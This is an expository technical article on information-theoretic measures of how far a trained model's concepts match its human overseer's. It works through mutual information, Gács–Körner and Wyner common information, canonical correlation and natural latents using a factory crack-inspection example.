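# Formal measures of the concepts a learned model shares with its human overseer

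## What it means for a model and its overseer to share a concept

Formal measures of shared concepts are mathematical tools for comparing how two parties internally describe the same things. Here the parties are an AI model and its overseer, the person or people who supervise the model and judge what it does. An overseer gives instructions and checks results using their own concepts, such as "cracked" or "safe". If the model sorts cases differently, it may satisfy the overseer on every case they check and fail on the next one. The mathematics predates the worry about AI. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces the general problem of finding what several observations of one thing have in common through statistics, information theory, signal processing and machine learning, which worked on it largely separately.

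In a hypothetical factory, a human inspector looks at each machine part and calls it cracked or sound, and a model does the same from a photograph. The factory puts together a test batch of 100 parts so that the inspector calls half of them cracked. The verdicts on this batch are as follows.

| | Model: cracked | Model: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: cracked | 48 | 2 |
| Inspector: sound | 2 | 48 |

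The model and the inspector disagree on 4 parts in 100. The inspector uses "cracked" to mean that the metal has a break that would grow under load. The table doesn't show what the model responds to. It may be the break, or it may be a thin dark line in the photograph. Most cracks produce such a line, but so do pen strokes and tool marks.

### Same predictions, different concepts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1975 that two theories can imply exactly the same observations and still posit different things to explain them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives the trivial example of swapping the words "molecule" and "electron" throughout physics. Neither word occurs in a report of an observation, so the predictions stay the same, but the new theory attributes to electrons what the old one attributed to molecules. Translating the words back recovers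 the original theory. Quine counted two theories as real alternatives only if no such translation reconciles them, and he left open whether such a pair could arise.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat this as the obstacle to any guarantee that a person and an AI share concepts. They call it indeterminacy, but philosophers usually call it the underdetermination of theory by evidence and reserve "indeterminacy" for Quine's separate thesis about translating languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that Quine's 1975 paper gives no independent argument for underdetermination and simply asserts it: "Surely there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways."

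Neural networks provide better evidence because researchers can inspect their internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows its behaviour on every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained the other by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the same picture. Their outputs match, but their internals differ drastically. The evolved network comes close to having one component for each regularity in the image, whereas the trained one splits single regularities into disconnected pieces and tangles them with others. These are toy networks in a position paper, and nobody can check a large model's behaviour on all inputs this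 way, but they show that two networks can behave identically and still represent the same thing differently.

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small image networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then went through the same final training on all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. The two networks in these pairs still disagreed on about 3.1% of test images, and their internal activations differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. This difference did not fade in five further pairs given five times as much final training.

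However, networks with different activations can still have the same concepts. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their activations, using 500 labelled examples per digit. The classifiers did almost equally well on both networks in a pair, with an average gap of 0.09 percentage points. Evidently both networks contained the information about which digit was present but arranged it differently.

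*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) describes a case from industrial inspection that is closer to what an overseer has to fear. The researchers studied a simple detector that flags a product as defective when its image lies far from images of good products. On bottles, pills and similar goods, it missed only 4% of defects. They found that it relied mostly on the defect itself but partly on fine-grained texture in the background. They then replaced the routine that shrinks the images with a better one, which smooths away such texture. Although the images had improved, the share of missed defects rose to 26%, which no one could have predicted from the original test scores.

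Wentworth and Lorell regard convergence on the same concepts as the normal outcome in practice. They point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search all conceivable meanings, and that researchers keep finding structure in neural networks that people can interpret. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states a more general hypothesis, that all neural systems would develop the same concepts at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. If that is true, mismatch becomes less of a problem as models grow. But the paper also cites evidence that people and machines do not necessarily share concepts at present. To find out whether a given model shares a given concept with its overseer, we have to define what sharing a concept means and then measure it.

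### The basic quantities

A *random variable* is a quantity whose value depends on which case comes up, with a probability for each value. If we draw one of the 100 parts at random, the inspector's verdict X and the model's verdict Y are random variables. In general, X and Y stand for the two parties' *views*, meaning whatever each has access to. Here each view is a single word.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable in bits:

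H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The inspector's verdict splits 50–50, so its entropy H(X) is 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. A 96–4 split has an entropy of 0.242 bits, because always guessing the more common verdict would be right 96% of the time.

*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. The inspector agrees with the model on 48 of the 50 parts the model labels cracked and on 48 of the 50 it labels sound. Each group splits 96% to 4%, so H(X|Y) = 0.242 bits. When H(X|Y) is zero, X is a function of Y, so anyone who knows Y can work out X without error.

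*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.242 = 0.758 bits

Mutual information can be zero even when the rate of agreement is high. Suppose an inspector finds 4 cracked parts in 100 on a production line, and a model passes every part. The two agree on 96 parts, but the model's verdict never varies, so it carries no information about the inspector's, and the mutual information is zero. Real production data resemble this example because most parts are good.

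The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

If P gives even odds that a part is cracked and Q gives a 90% chance, then D(P‖Q) = 0.74 bits and D(Q‖P) = 0.53 bits, so the order matters. Mutual information is also a KL divergence. If the two verdicts were independent, each cell of the table would hold 25 parts. The divergence of the actual table from this independent one is again 0.758 bits. Later measures use KL divergence mainly as an error term for how badly a condition fails.

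Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third, Λ, if, once Λ is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In symbols, p(x, y|λ) = p(x|λ) p(y|λ). Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with two microphones that record one speaker, each with its own background noise. The recordings resemble each other only because of the voice, so they are independent given the voice. The voice is a *latent*, a variable that someone posits to explain what they observe but doesn't observe directly.

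Quine's problem also arises for latents, because different latents can explain the same verdicts. One explanation of the inspection table takes the latent Λ to be the true state of the part, cracked or sound with equal probability, and supposes that the inspector and the model each mistake it 2.04% of the time, independently. They then disagree on 2 × 0.0204 × 0.9796, or about 4%, of parts. Another explanation takes Λ to be the inspector's own verdict, which the model gets wrong on 4% of parts. Both explanations make the verdicts conditionally independent given Λ, and both yield the same table. The two latents differ on about 2% of parts, but no number of further verdicts from the same line would show which explanation is correct.

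We can also observe a model's representations directly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's *representation* at a given layer as a table of numbers with one row per input and one column per neuron. For three parts and two neurons, the rows might be (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.7). If we swap the two neurons along with their outgoing connections, the columns swap too, but the network still computes the same thing. Comparing two such tables entry by entry is therefore useless, and similarity scores, which grade how alike two representations are, differ mainly in which rearrangements they ignore. A representation is also not a latent, and the claim that some pattern in its numbers stands for "crack" needs its own evidence.

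### Three questions

The inspector and the model can "share the concept of a crack" in at least three senses, and a pair may do well in one sense and badly in another.

Sharing a concept can be a matter of *how much* the model and its overseer share. Mutual information is one measure of this, and for the verdicts it is 0.758 bits out of a possible 1. Such a measure doesn't identify what they share. It would be 0.758 bits whether the model had learned to recognize broken metal or dark lines.

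Sharing a concept can mean that there is *a single variable that both parties hold*. Karakasis and Saad imagine two camera systems at a road intersection, built by different manufacturers and using different labels. Where system A outputs "car", system B outputs "sedan" or "SUV". One can still relabel both outputs so that they always match, and the finest common labelling in their example is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. Each system can compute that label from its own output, and the label shows what the systems share as well as how much. The two microphones share something in a looser sense, because the voice accounts for everything the recordings have in common but neither recording determines it exactly. The inspector and the model have four disagreements, which raises the question of which sense to use for them.

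Sharing a concept can also mean that *one party's concept translates into the other's*. A concept translates into another if the second is a function of the first, so that the conditional entropy of the second given the first is zero. Translation may work in only one direction. "Sedan" and "SUV" both translate into "car" without loss, but if half of cars are sedans and half are SUVs, recovering the type from "car" takes one more bit per car. An overseer mostly needs to recover their own concept from the model's internals, and can tolerate a model that draws extra distinctions. Wentworth and Lorell study the most demanding version of the problem, which asks when one party can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's without knowing which latent the other uses. Their answer is the natural latent, which meets two conditions on how it relates to the observations.

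In a small example from Karakasis and Saad, one party sees the results of two fair coin tosses, A and B, and the other sees A and a third toss, C. They share 1 bit of mutual information, and both hold the variable A. But the second party's view cannot be translated into the whole of the first's, because A and C give no information about B.

### What can stand for the overseer

Researchers cannot record an overseer's concept the way they record a network's activations, so every measurement uses a substitute for it. Marconato (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, criticizes most work on interpretable concepts for neglecting this human side altogether.

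The usual substitute is a set of labels, the inspector's verdicts on many parts. Labels are easy to collect, but they leave out the grounds for each verdict and contain mistakes. According to *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification*, people who inspect every machined product by eye find 50–80% of the defective ones. In *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts*, two rounds of annotation agreed on whether a video frame contained a defect 92% of the time, and the researchers then used a reconciled set of labels as the truth. The model in the example agrees with the inspector 96% of the time, more than the annotators agreed with each other, but a score against reconciled labels would not show this. Even a correct label doesn't show how someone reached it. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the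 Visual Inspection*, an eye-tracking study of aircraft engine blades, describes a blade with two defects. An inspector found the larger one and moved on, while an engineer kept looking and found both, but the label "defective" fits either search. For some categories, there may be no single concept to label. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses hate speech as its example of a boundary on which even trained annotators systematically disagree.

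Similarity judgments require less vocabulary. An experimenter shows the inspector three parts and asks which two are most alike. Enough answers give a map of how the parts relate, with gradations that a yes-or-no label lacks. The map doesn't show in what respect the parts are alike, since the inspector may pair two parts because both are cracked or because both are rusty. Quine saw a deeper difficulty. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that each person's standards of similarity are private, and that people still agree on what counts as a rabbit because natural selection has made their standards roughly alike. That explanation is more plausible for rabbits than for hairline cracks, and it is weaker still for agreement between a person and a network, which doesn't share our ancestry.

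A written taxonomy, such as a factory's catalogue of defects, is public and names its categories. It can define a crack as a separation of material and so distinguish it from a scratch. But it contains only what experts managed to put into words, and it tends to omit the borderline cases where an inspector's skill matters most. Competent people also draw up different taxonomies of the same traffic, as the two camera systems show.

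The last option is to assume a probabilistic model of the person. Wentworth and Lorell treat both parties as Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to what they may observe and explain the observations by latents. Only this stand-in gives the overseer latents about which one can prove theorems, but it does so by assumption. Whether the inspector reasons with any such variable is an empirical question. One might instead try to learn the model of the person from data. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and they also used its internal activations to predict human brain activity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that reproducing behaviour, or even neural responses, does not imply that the underlying mechanisms are the same. This fair objection raises the same problem as the cracked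 parts example, except that the uncertainty is now about the person.

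## Three classical answers to what two variables have in common

Once an overseer has chosen a stand-in for their concept, such as the inspector's verdicts, they can ask what the stand-in has in common with the model's view. One answer is mutual information, which is 0.758 bits for the inspector and the model. Information theorists later added two more answers, both called "common information". Peter Gács and János Körner (1973) looked for a variable that each party can compute from its own view alone. Aaron Wyner (1975) looked for the simplest latent that explains why the two views are related. On the inspector's table, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits and Wyner's is 0.955 bits, so the answer depends heavily on which definition the overseer adopts.

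### A variable that both parties can compute

Suppose the inspector applies a rule f to their view, the model applies a rule g to its own, and the two cannot communicate. If the rules always give the same result, that result is a shared variable W. The *Gács–Körner common information* is the largest entropy that such a variable can have:

K(X;Y) = max H(W), subject to W = f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1

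A pair of rules that answers "object" to everything always qualifies, because the two parties never disagree, but the answer has zero entropy and so carries no information. Maximizing the entropy instead selects the most detailed shared variable, which is called the *common part* of X and Y. It is unique except for the names of its values. In the example of the two traffic cameras, the common part was the label "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" or "person".

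When both views have finitely many values, we can read the common part off a graph. Write the values of X in one column and the values of Y in another, and draw a line between two values if they ever occur together. The graph may fall into separate pieces with no line between them, which mathematicians call *connected components*. The common part is the label of the component. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, give a small distribution with two components. With factory labels added, it looks like this:

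| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline crack | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Open crack | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratch | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Here the inspector uses four words and the model outputs four codes. The two words for kinds of crack occur only with codes 1 and 2, and the other two words occur only with codes 3 and 4. Each party can therefore tell from its own label which component a part belongs to. The common part is "cracked or not cracked", and K is 1 bit because the two components are equally likely.

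No shared variable can be more detailed than this. Yu and Tan (2022) prove the general result in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*. The idea is to follow the lines of the graph. If any rules f and g always agree, they must give "hairline crack" and code 1 the same value, because the two sometimes occur together. Code 1 also occurs with "open crack", which must then receive that value too. Repeating this step gives everything in the component the same value, so no shared variable can separate hairline cracks from open ones.

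The same argument shows that the common part is fragile. Salamatian and colleagues add one weak line between the two components. In the factory, this would mean that the model very occasionally outputs code 3 for an open crack. The line joins the graph into one piece, so f and g must be constant and K falls from 1 bit to 0. This happens however rare the new combination is, because the graph depends only on which probabilities are zero.

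The inspector's original table has no zeros, because each kind of disagreement occurs on 2 parts in 100. The graph is therefore in one piece, and K is 0. We can also check this directly, since a yes-or-no verdict allows only two rules that are not constant, the verdict itself and its opposite, and neither always matches the model's verdict. By this definition, the inspector and the model have no concept of a crack in common, although they agree on 96 parts in 100.

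### What one per cent of noise does

For a simpler example, let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of X, except that an independent fair bit sometimes replaces the copy. The replacement matches X half the time, so replacing 1% of copies makes X and Y differ in 0.5% of cases.

| Copies replaced | X and Y differ | Gács–Körner common information | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
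| 1% | 0.5% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 5% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

Adding 1% noise removes all of the Gács–Körner common information but less than 5% of the mutual information. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2014) describes the same drop on a larger graph, where the Gács–Körner common information is 1 bit without noise and 0 with any amount of noise.

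Pooling many cases, as error-correcting codes do, would not let the parties overcome the noise. In "Common information is far less than mutual information", Gács and Körner let each party see a long sequence of cases and required only that the chance of a mismatch shrink towards zero as the sequence grows. As Yu and Tan explain, the parties still cannot extract more matching bits per case than the entropy of the common part, which is zero for the inspector and the model.

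An overseer also cannot establish from a finite test that a probability is exactly zero. Suppose the inspector and the model had agreed on all 100 parts. If they really disagree on 3% of parts, a batch of 100 would still show no disagreement about 5% of the time. The test would therefore be compatible with a common information of either 1 bit or 0. To claim a positive value, the overseer has to assume that some combinations are impossible, for instance because of the system's design. Researchers rarely have grounds for that assumption with trained networks, so they use relaxed versions of the definition.

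### Maximal correlation and its linear form

A related quantity changes gradually as noise increases. Suppose each party converts its view into a number by any rule it likes. The *maximal correlation* of X and Y is the highest correlation that the two numbers can reach:

ρₘ(X;Y) = max E[f(X) g(Y)], over all f and g for which f(X) and g(Y) have mean 0 and variance 1

Here E denotes the average over cases. The result lies between 0, for independent views, and 1. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that a non-constant common part exists only if the maximal correlation is 1, and under mild conditions the converse holds too. To see why, expand the average squared difference between the two numbers:

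E[(f(X) − g(Y))²] = 2 − 2 E[f(X) g(Y)]

If the correlation is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so f(X) and g(Y) are always equal and form a shared variable. Conversely, we can turn any non-constant shared variable into numbers, then shift and scale them to mean 0 and variance 1 to get a correlation of 1. For continuous views, functions can approach a correlation of 1 without reaching it, and then there is no non-constant shared variable. According to Karakasis and Saad, this cannot happen if one view has finitely many values or the joint density satisfies an integrability condition.

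The maximal correlation between the inspector's and the model's verdicts is 0.92. Each verdict has only two possible values, so there is no real choice of rule for turning them into numbers. We can write cracked as 1 and sound as −1 and take the ordinary correlation, which is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. Because this is less than 1, it confirms that the verdicts have no common part. In the noise example, replacing 1% of the copies lowers the maximal correlation only from 1 to 0.99.

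But a maximal correlation of 1 doesn't mean that the parties share much. Suppose one tray in 1,000 arrives empty, and the inspector and the model both always notice. On all other trays, their verdicts are unrelated. "Empty or not" is then a shared variable, so the maximal correlation is 1, but the entropy of that variable is only 0.011 bits. Measuring everything the parties share takes more than the best pair of functions. Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, take the best pair, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They prove that the pairs whose correlation is exactly 1 together make up the common part. The table of words and codes has one such pair, which assigns 1 to everything in the first component and −1 to everything in the second.

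Nobody can search through all possible functions of a layer with thousands of neurons. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, makes the search manageable by allowing only weighted sums. Hotelling had two reading scores and two arithmetic scores for each child, and he looked for the weighted sum of reading scores that correlated most strongly with some weighted sum of arithmetic scores. The method then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

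A weighted sum of neurons can match a human's measurements more closely than any single neuron does. Suppose an inspector measures the length of each crack. One neuron's activation is the crack length plus the brightness of the photograph, and another's is the brightness alone. If length and brightness are independent and vary equally, the first neuron's correlation with the inspector's measurements is 0.71 and the second's is 0. CCA subtracts the second neuron from the first and obtains a correlation of 1.

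CCA can also miss a match because it only considers weighted sums. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². The ordinary correlation between X and Y is zero, so CCA finds nothing. But X determines Y, so the common part is Y, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. Although a canonical correlation of 1 implies a common part, a lower one doesn't rule it out. For jointly Gaussian variables (those that follow a two-dimensional bell curve), this restriction doesn't matter, because the maximal correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation.

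These statements are about true distributions, and estimates from samples can be wrong. Karakasis and Saad warn that if the set of allowed functions is rich enough, the functions themselves can produce the agreement on the available data. For example, with 100 parts and 1,000 neurons, some weighted sum of activations will almost always reproduce the inspector's 100 verdicts exactly, even if the network does not represent cracks at all.

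### The simplest latent that explains the dependence

Wyner dropped the requirement that either party be able to compute the shared variable. He required instead that a latent Λ account for the whole relation between the views, as the speaker's voice does for the two microphone recordings. *Wyner's common information* is the least information that such a latent can carry about the two views:

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all Λ such that X and Y are conditionally independent given Λ

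Without the minimization, the task would be trivial, because the inspector's verdict X always qualifies as Λ. Once we know X, Y adds no information about it.

The two explanations of the inspection table from the previous section both meet Wyner's condition, and under his definition the better one is the one whose Λ carries less information about the two verdicts. If Λ is the inspector's verdict, it carries 1 bit. If Λ is the true state of the part, which each party mistakes 2.04% of the time, it carries 0.955 bits. The true state has 1 bit of uncertainty before the verdicts are known. When the verdicts agree, almost none remains, but on the 4% of parts where they disagree, both states are still equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.045 bits, which leaves 0.955. Wyner proved that, for a table of this kind, no latent that meets his condition carries less.

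Wyner's definition gives an overseer a precise sense of "simplest explanation", but the simplest explanation may not be the true one. If the factory trained the model to copy the inspector's verdicts, for example, the latent that needs more bits may well describe what happened.

Wyner's quantity copes well with noise. When an independent bit replaces 1% of the copies in the earlier example, it falls only from 1 bit to 0.995 bits. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that a small change in the joint distribution always causes a small change in Wyner's common information but can make the Gács–Körner value jump.

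### Why the three quantities are always in the same order

For any two views, the Gács–Körner common information is at most the mutual information, which is at most Wyner's common information:

K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y)

The proof also uses the *conditional mutual information* I(X;Y|W), which is the average mutual information that remains between X and Y once W is known, and is never negative.

For the first inequality, let W be the common part. W is a function of X, so listing it alongside X adds nothing, and we can split the mutual information in two:

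I(X;Y) = I(X,W;Y) = I(W;Y) + I(X;Y|W) = H(W) + I(X;Y|W)

The last step holds because W is also a function of Y, so knowing Y leaves no uncertainty about W. H(W) is the Gács–Körner common information, and the other term cannot be negative.

For the second inequality, let Λ be any latent that makes the views conditionally independent. Whatever Y reveals about X must then come through Λ, so Λ carries at least as much information about X as Y does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Λ also carries at least as much about both views together as about X alone. Therefore:

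I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ I(X;Λ) ≥ I(X;Y)

Since this is true of every suitable latent, it is true of the cheapest one.

The gap between K and I is I(X;Y|W), the dependence between X and Y that remains once the common part W is known. Banerjee writes the gap between I and C as the smallest possible value of I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X). The two terms measure what each view adds to our knowledge of the latent Λ once we have the other. This second gap would be zero if each view alone revealed everything about the latent that both reveal together. Both kinds of gap reappear as error terms in the theory of natural latents.

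### Two worked cases

**A bit flipped 10% of the time.** Let X be a fair bit and let Y be X, flipped with probability 0.1. All four combinations occur, so K is 0. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. Then:

I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Wyner's optimal latent is another fair bit. X and Y are both noisy copies of it, each flipped independently with probability a. The two copies differ when exactly one of them is flipped, so 2a(1 − a) must equal 0.1, which gives a = 0.0528. The information that Λ carries is the joint entropy of the views, 1 + h(0.1), minus the uncertainty that remains about them once Λ is known, 2h(a):

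C(X;Y) = 1 + 0.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits

Even a person who sees both X and Y can't be certain of this latent's value. If both are 0, the latent may still be 1, because both may have been flipped.

**Gaussians with correlation 0.9.** Suppose the inspector and the model each estimate the length of a crack, and their estimates, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ = 0.9. The maximal correlation is also 0.9, so by Witsenhausen's theorem they have no common part and K is 0. The mutual information is:

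I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) = −½ log₂(0.19) = 1.198 bits

A suitable latent is a standard Gaussian Λ. Each estimate is √0.9 times Λ plus √0.1 times an independent standard Gaussian error. Karakasis and Saad give the resulting value, which Xu, Liu and Chen derived:

C(X;Y) = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = ½ log₂(19) = 2.124 bits

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a gap of log₂(1 + ρ), or 0.926 bits here. The gap grows towards one bit as the correlation approaches 1, so explaining why two almost identical estimates match takes about one bit more than the information they share. For the flipped bit, the gap instead vanishes as flips become rarer.

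A communication problem called the *Gray–Wyner network* shows where the extra bits come from. A sender has a long sequence of pairs (X, Y). One receiver must recover the X values and another the Y values. The sender has one channel that reaches both receivers and a private channel to each. For the bit flipped 10% of the time, the sender must transmit at least 1.469 bits per pair in total, the joint entropy of X and Y. Wyner's common information is the least the shared channel can carry while the total stays at this minimum. Here the shared channel carries 0.873 bits and each private channel carries 0.298 bits. Each receiver therefore gets 1.171 bits per pair, although its own sequence has an entropy of only 1 bit per value, so it receives some information it doesn't need.

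Yu and Tan show that the Gács–Körner common information, by contrast, is the most that the same network's shared channel can carry if no receiver gets more than the entropy of its own sequence. For the flipped bit, this is 0, because any use of the shared channel would send at least one receiver information it doesn't need.

### When all three agree

The three quantities are equal exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given their common part V, the variable that both parties can compute. V then accounts for all the dependence between X and Y. Equivalently, each view consists of V and a private remainder, and the two remainders are independent given V.

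The table of words and codes meets this condition. Once we know that a part is cracked, knowing whether the inspector chose "hairline" or "open" doesn't help us predict whether the model outputs code 1 or 2. All three definitions therefore give the same answer, "cracked or not cracked", with a value of 1 bit.

Now suppose the model is somewhat sensitive to the kind of crack. It assigns code 1 to hairline cracks three times out of four, and code 2 to open cracks equally often. The common part is still "cracked or not cracked", but it no longer explains all the dependence between the two variables, so the three measures give different values.

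| Pair of views | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector and model | 0 | 0.758 | 0.955 |
| Bit flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Gaussians with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.198 | 2.124 |
| Words and codes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words and codes, partly matched cracks | 1 | 1.094 | 1.305 |

All values are in bits. In the last row, an overseer can rely on the shared distinction between cracked and uncracked parts but not on the partial match between kinds of crack. Mutual information adds the two together and doesn't show how much comes from each.

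### More than two parties

An overseer may be a panel of people, and both definitions of common information extend to any number of views. Karakasis and Saad explain that adding a view can never raise the Gács–Körner quantity or lower Wyner's. A value for a large panel is therefore not comparable with a value for two parties under either definition. For example, suppose A, B and D are independent fair bits, and three parties see A and B, B and D, and D and A respectively. Any two parties have exactly one bit in common under both definitions. For all three together, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 because no bit appears in every view, while Wyner's is 3 bits because a latent variable has to account for all three pairwise matches.

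Wyner's definition left open which latent is the real one, and adding a third judge can help answer that. Verdicts from the model and one inspector cannot show whether the latent is the inspector's verdict or the part's true state, but adding a second inspector's verdicts on the same parts can. Among the parts that the first inspector calls cracked, the model and the second inspector will call parts sound independently of each other if the latent is the first inspector's verdict. If the latent is the true state, they will tend to call the same parts sound, because the first inspector was wrong about those parts.

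Karakasis and Saad give a condition, due to Joseph Kruskal, under which only one latent with a given number of values fits the joint distribution of three or more views, apart from the names of the values. Three yes-or-no verdicts with a two-valued latent meet this condition if each verdict depends on the latent. The verdicts must also be conditionally independent given the latent. If both inspectors mistake the same pen strokes for cracks, their errors are related, and a two-valued latent fitted to the data may not be the true state of the part.

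### What two sources share about something else

The quantities so far describe only the two views, but an overseer may care more about the information they carry about a third variable T, such as whether the part later breaks under load. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that X and Y jointly carry about T into four parts: I(X,Y;T) = R + U_X + U_Y + S. R is redundant information, which either source provides alone. U_X is information that only X provides, and U_Y is information that only Y provides. S is synergistic information, which is available only from the two sources together. The results can differ completely from those for common information. If X and Y are independent fair bits and T indicates whether they differ, X and Y have nothing in common under any of the three classical definitions. Neither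 alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it, so S is 1 bit. Conversely, an inspector and a model may both respond to rust, and so have much in common, even if rust has no bearing on whether the part breaks.

Ordinary mutual information yields only three equations for the four parts, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of R. Williams and Beer's own definition drew objections at once. It assigns 1 bit of redundant information to two independent bits when T is simply a copy of both, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) recount in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches without reaching a consensus. Defining redundant information as what the common part reveals about T avoids the 1-bit result, but this measure is again fragile, since it is zero whenever the sources have no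 common part. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) gives an example where this choice makes the synergy −0.123 bits, and a negative amount of information is hard to interpret. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that three natural requirements conflict once there are three or more sources: no part is negative, independent sources share nothing about a copy of themselves, and renaming the values of T changes nothing. Suppose T records three bits, any two of which are independent and determine the third. Up to renaming, T is a copy of any two of the bits, so no two of them can share information about T. Each provides 1 bit about T, which adds up to 3 bits, but T contains only 2, so some other part must be negative to make up the difference. With two sources, at least one known measure meets all three requirements,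 so a comparison of one inspector with one model avoids this conflict but still requires a choice between rival definitions.

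## Natural latents: concepts guaranteed to translate between agents

Common information describes what two known views share, so it is less useful when an overseer has never seen the latents their network uses to model the world. For that case, Wentworth and Lorell give a test that the overseer can apply to their own concept. If the concept passes and a few premises hold, it is a function of the network's latent, whatever that latent is.

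Suppose a factory photographs the front and back of every part. Half the parts are steel and half are brass, and either photograph shows the colour of the metal. Nothing else links the two photographs, because dust and glare affect each side independently. An overseer explains the matching colours by the latent "steel or brass". A network instead uses the latent "which of three suppliers made the part", where two suppliers use only steel and the third uses only brass. The supplier determines the metal, so anyone who knows the network's latent can work out the overseer's. The same would be true of any other latent that explains the match.

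### The set-up

As Bayesian agents, both parties have a *generative model*, a probability distribution over observations and latents together. X and Y used to stand for one party's view each. Here X₁ and X₂ stand for two parts of the world that both parties predict, such as the two photographs. Wentworth and Lorell assume the following:

- **Agreement:** both parties assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
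- **Common division:** both parties split what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- **Mediation:** each party's latent makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent.

Mediation has to hold only under the party's own model. A latent Λ that satisfies it is a *mediator*, and its error is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from one in which mediation holds exactly. With two observables, this error is the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains after conditioning on Λ.

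The overseer's test adds a second condition, *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

Λ is redundant to within ε if H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε, meaning that either observable alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or within a stated error. In the example, the metal is a natural latent. The supplier is a mediator but isn't redundant, because a photograph of steel doesn't show which of the two steel suppliers made the part. A constant such as "this is a machine part" is redundant but isn't a mediator, because it doesn't explain why the colours match.

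Gács and Körner required a shared variable to be exactly redundant, and Wyner required a latent to satisfy mediation. An exact natural latent therefore exists only if the common part accounts for all the dependence between the observables, which is when the three classical measures agree. In the table of words and codes, "cracked or not cracked" is an exact natural latent. When the codes partly matched the kinds of crack, this variable was still perfectly redundant but left 0.094 bits of dependence unexplained, so it was a natural latent only to within that error.

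### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The main theorem is that any redundant latent R is a function of any mediator M over the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but the exact case also has a short elementary proof. Fix a value m of M and a possible value r of R, and let p be the probability of r given m.

1. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal R, the probability that both equal r is p.
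2. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given m, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). The probability that both equal r is therefore p × p.
3. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.

Once we know m, every value of R is either certain or impossible, so M determines R. The proof works for any number of observables if at least two of them each determine R.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

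H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

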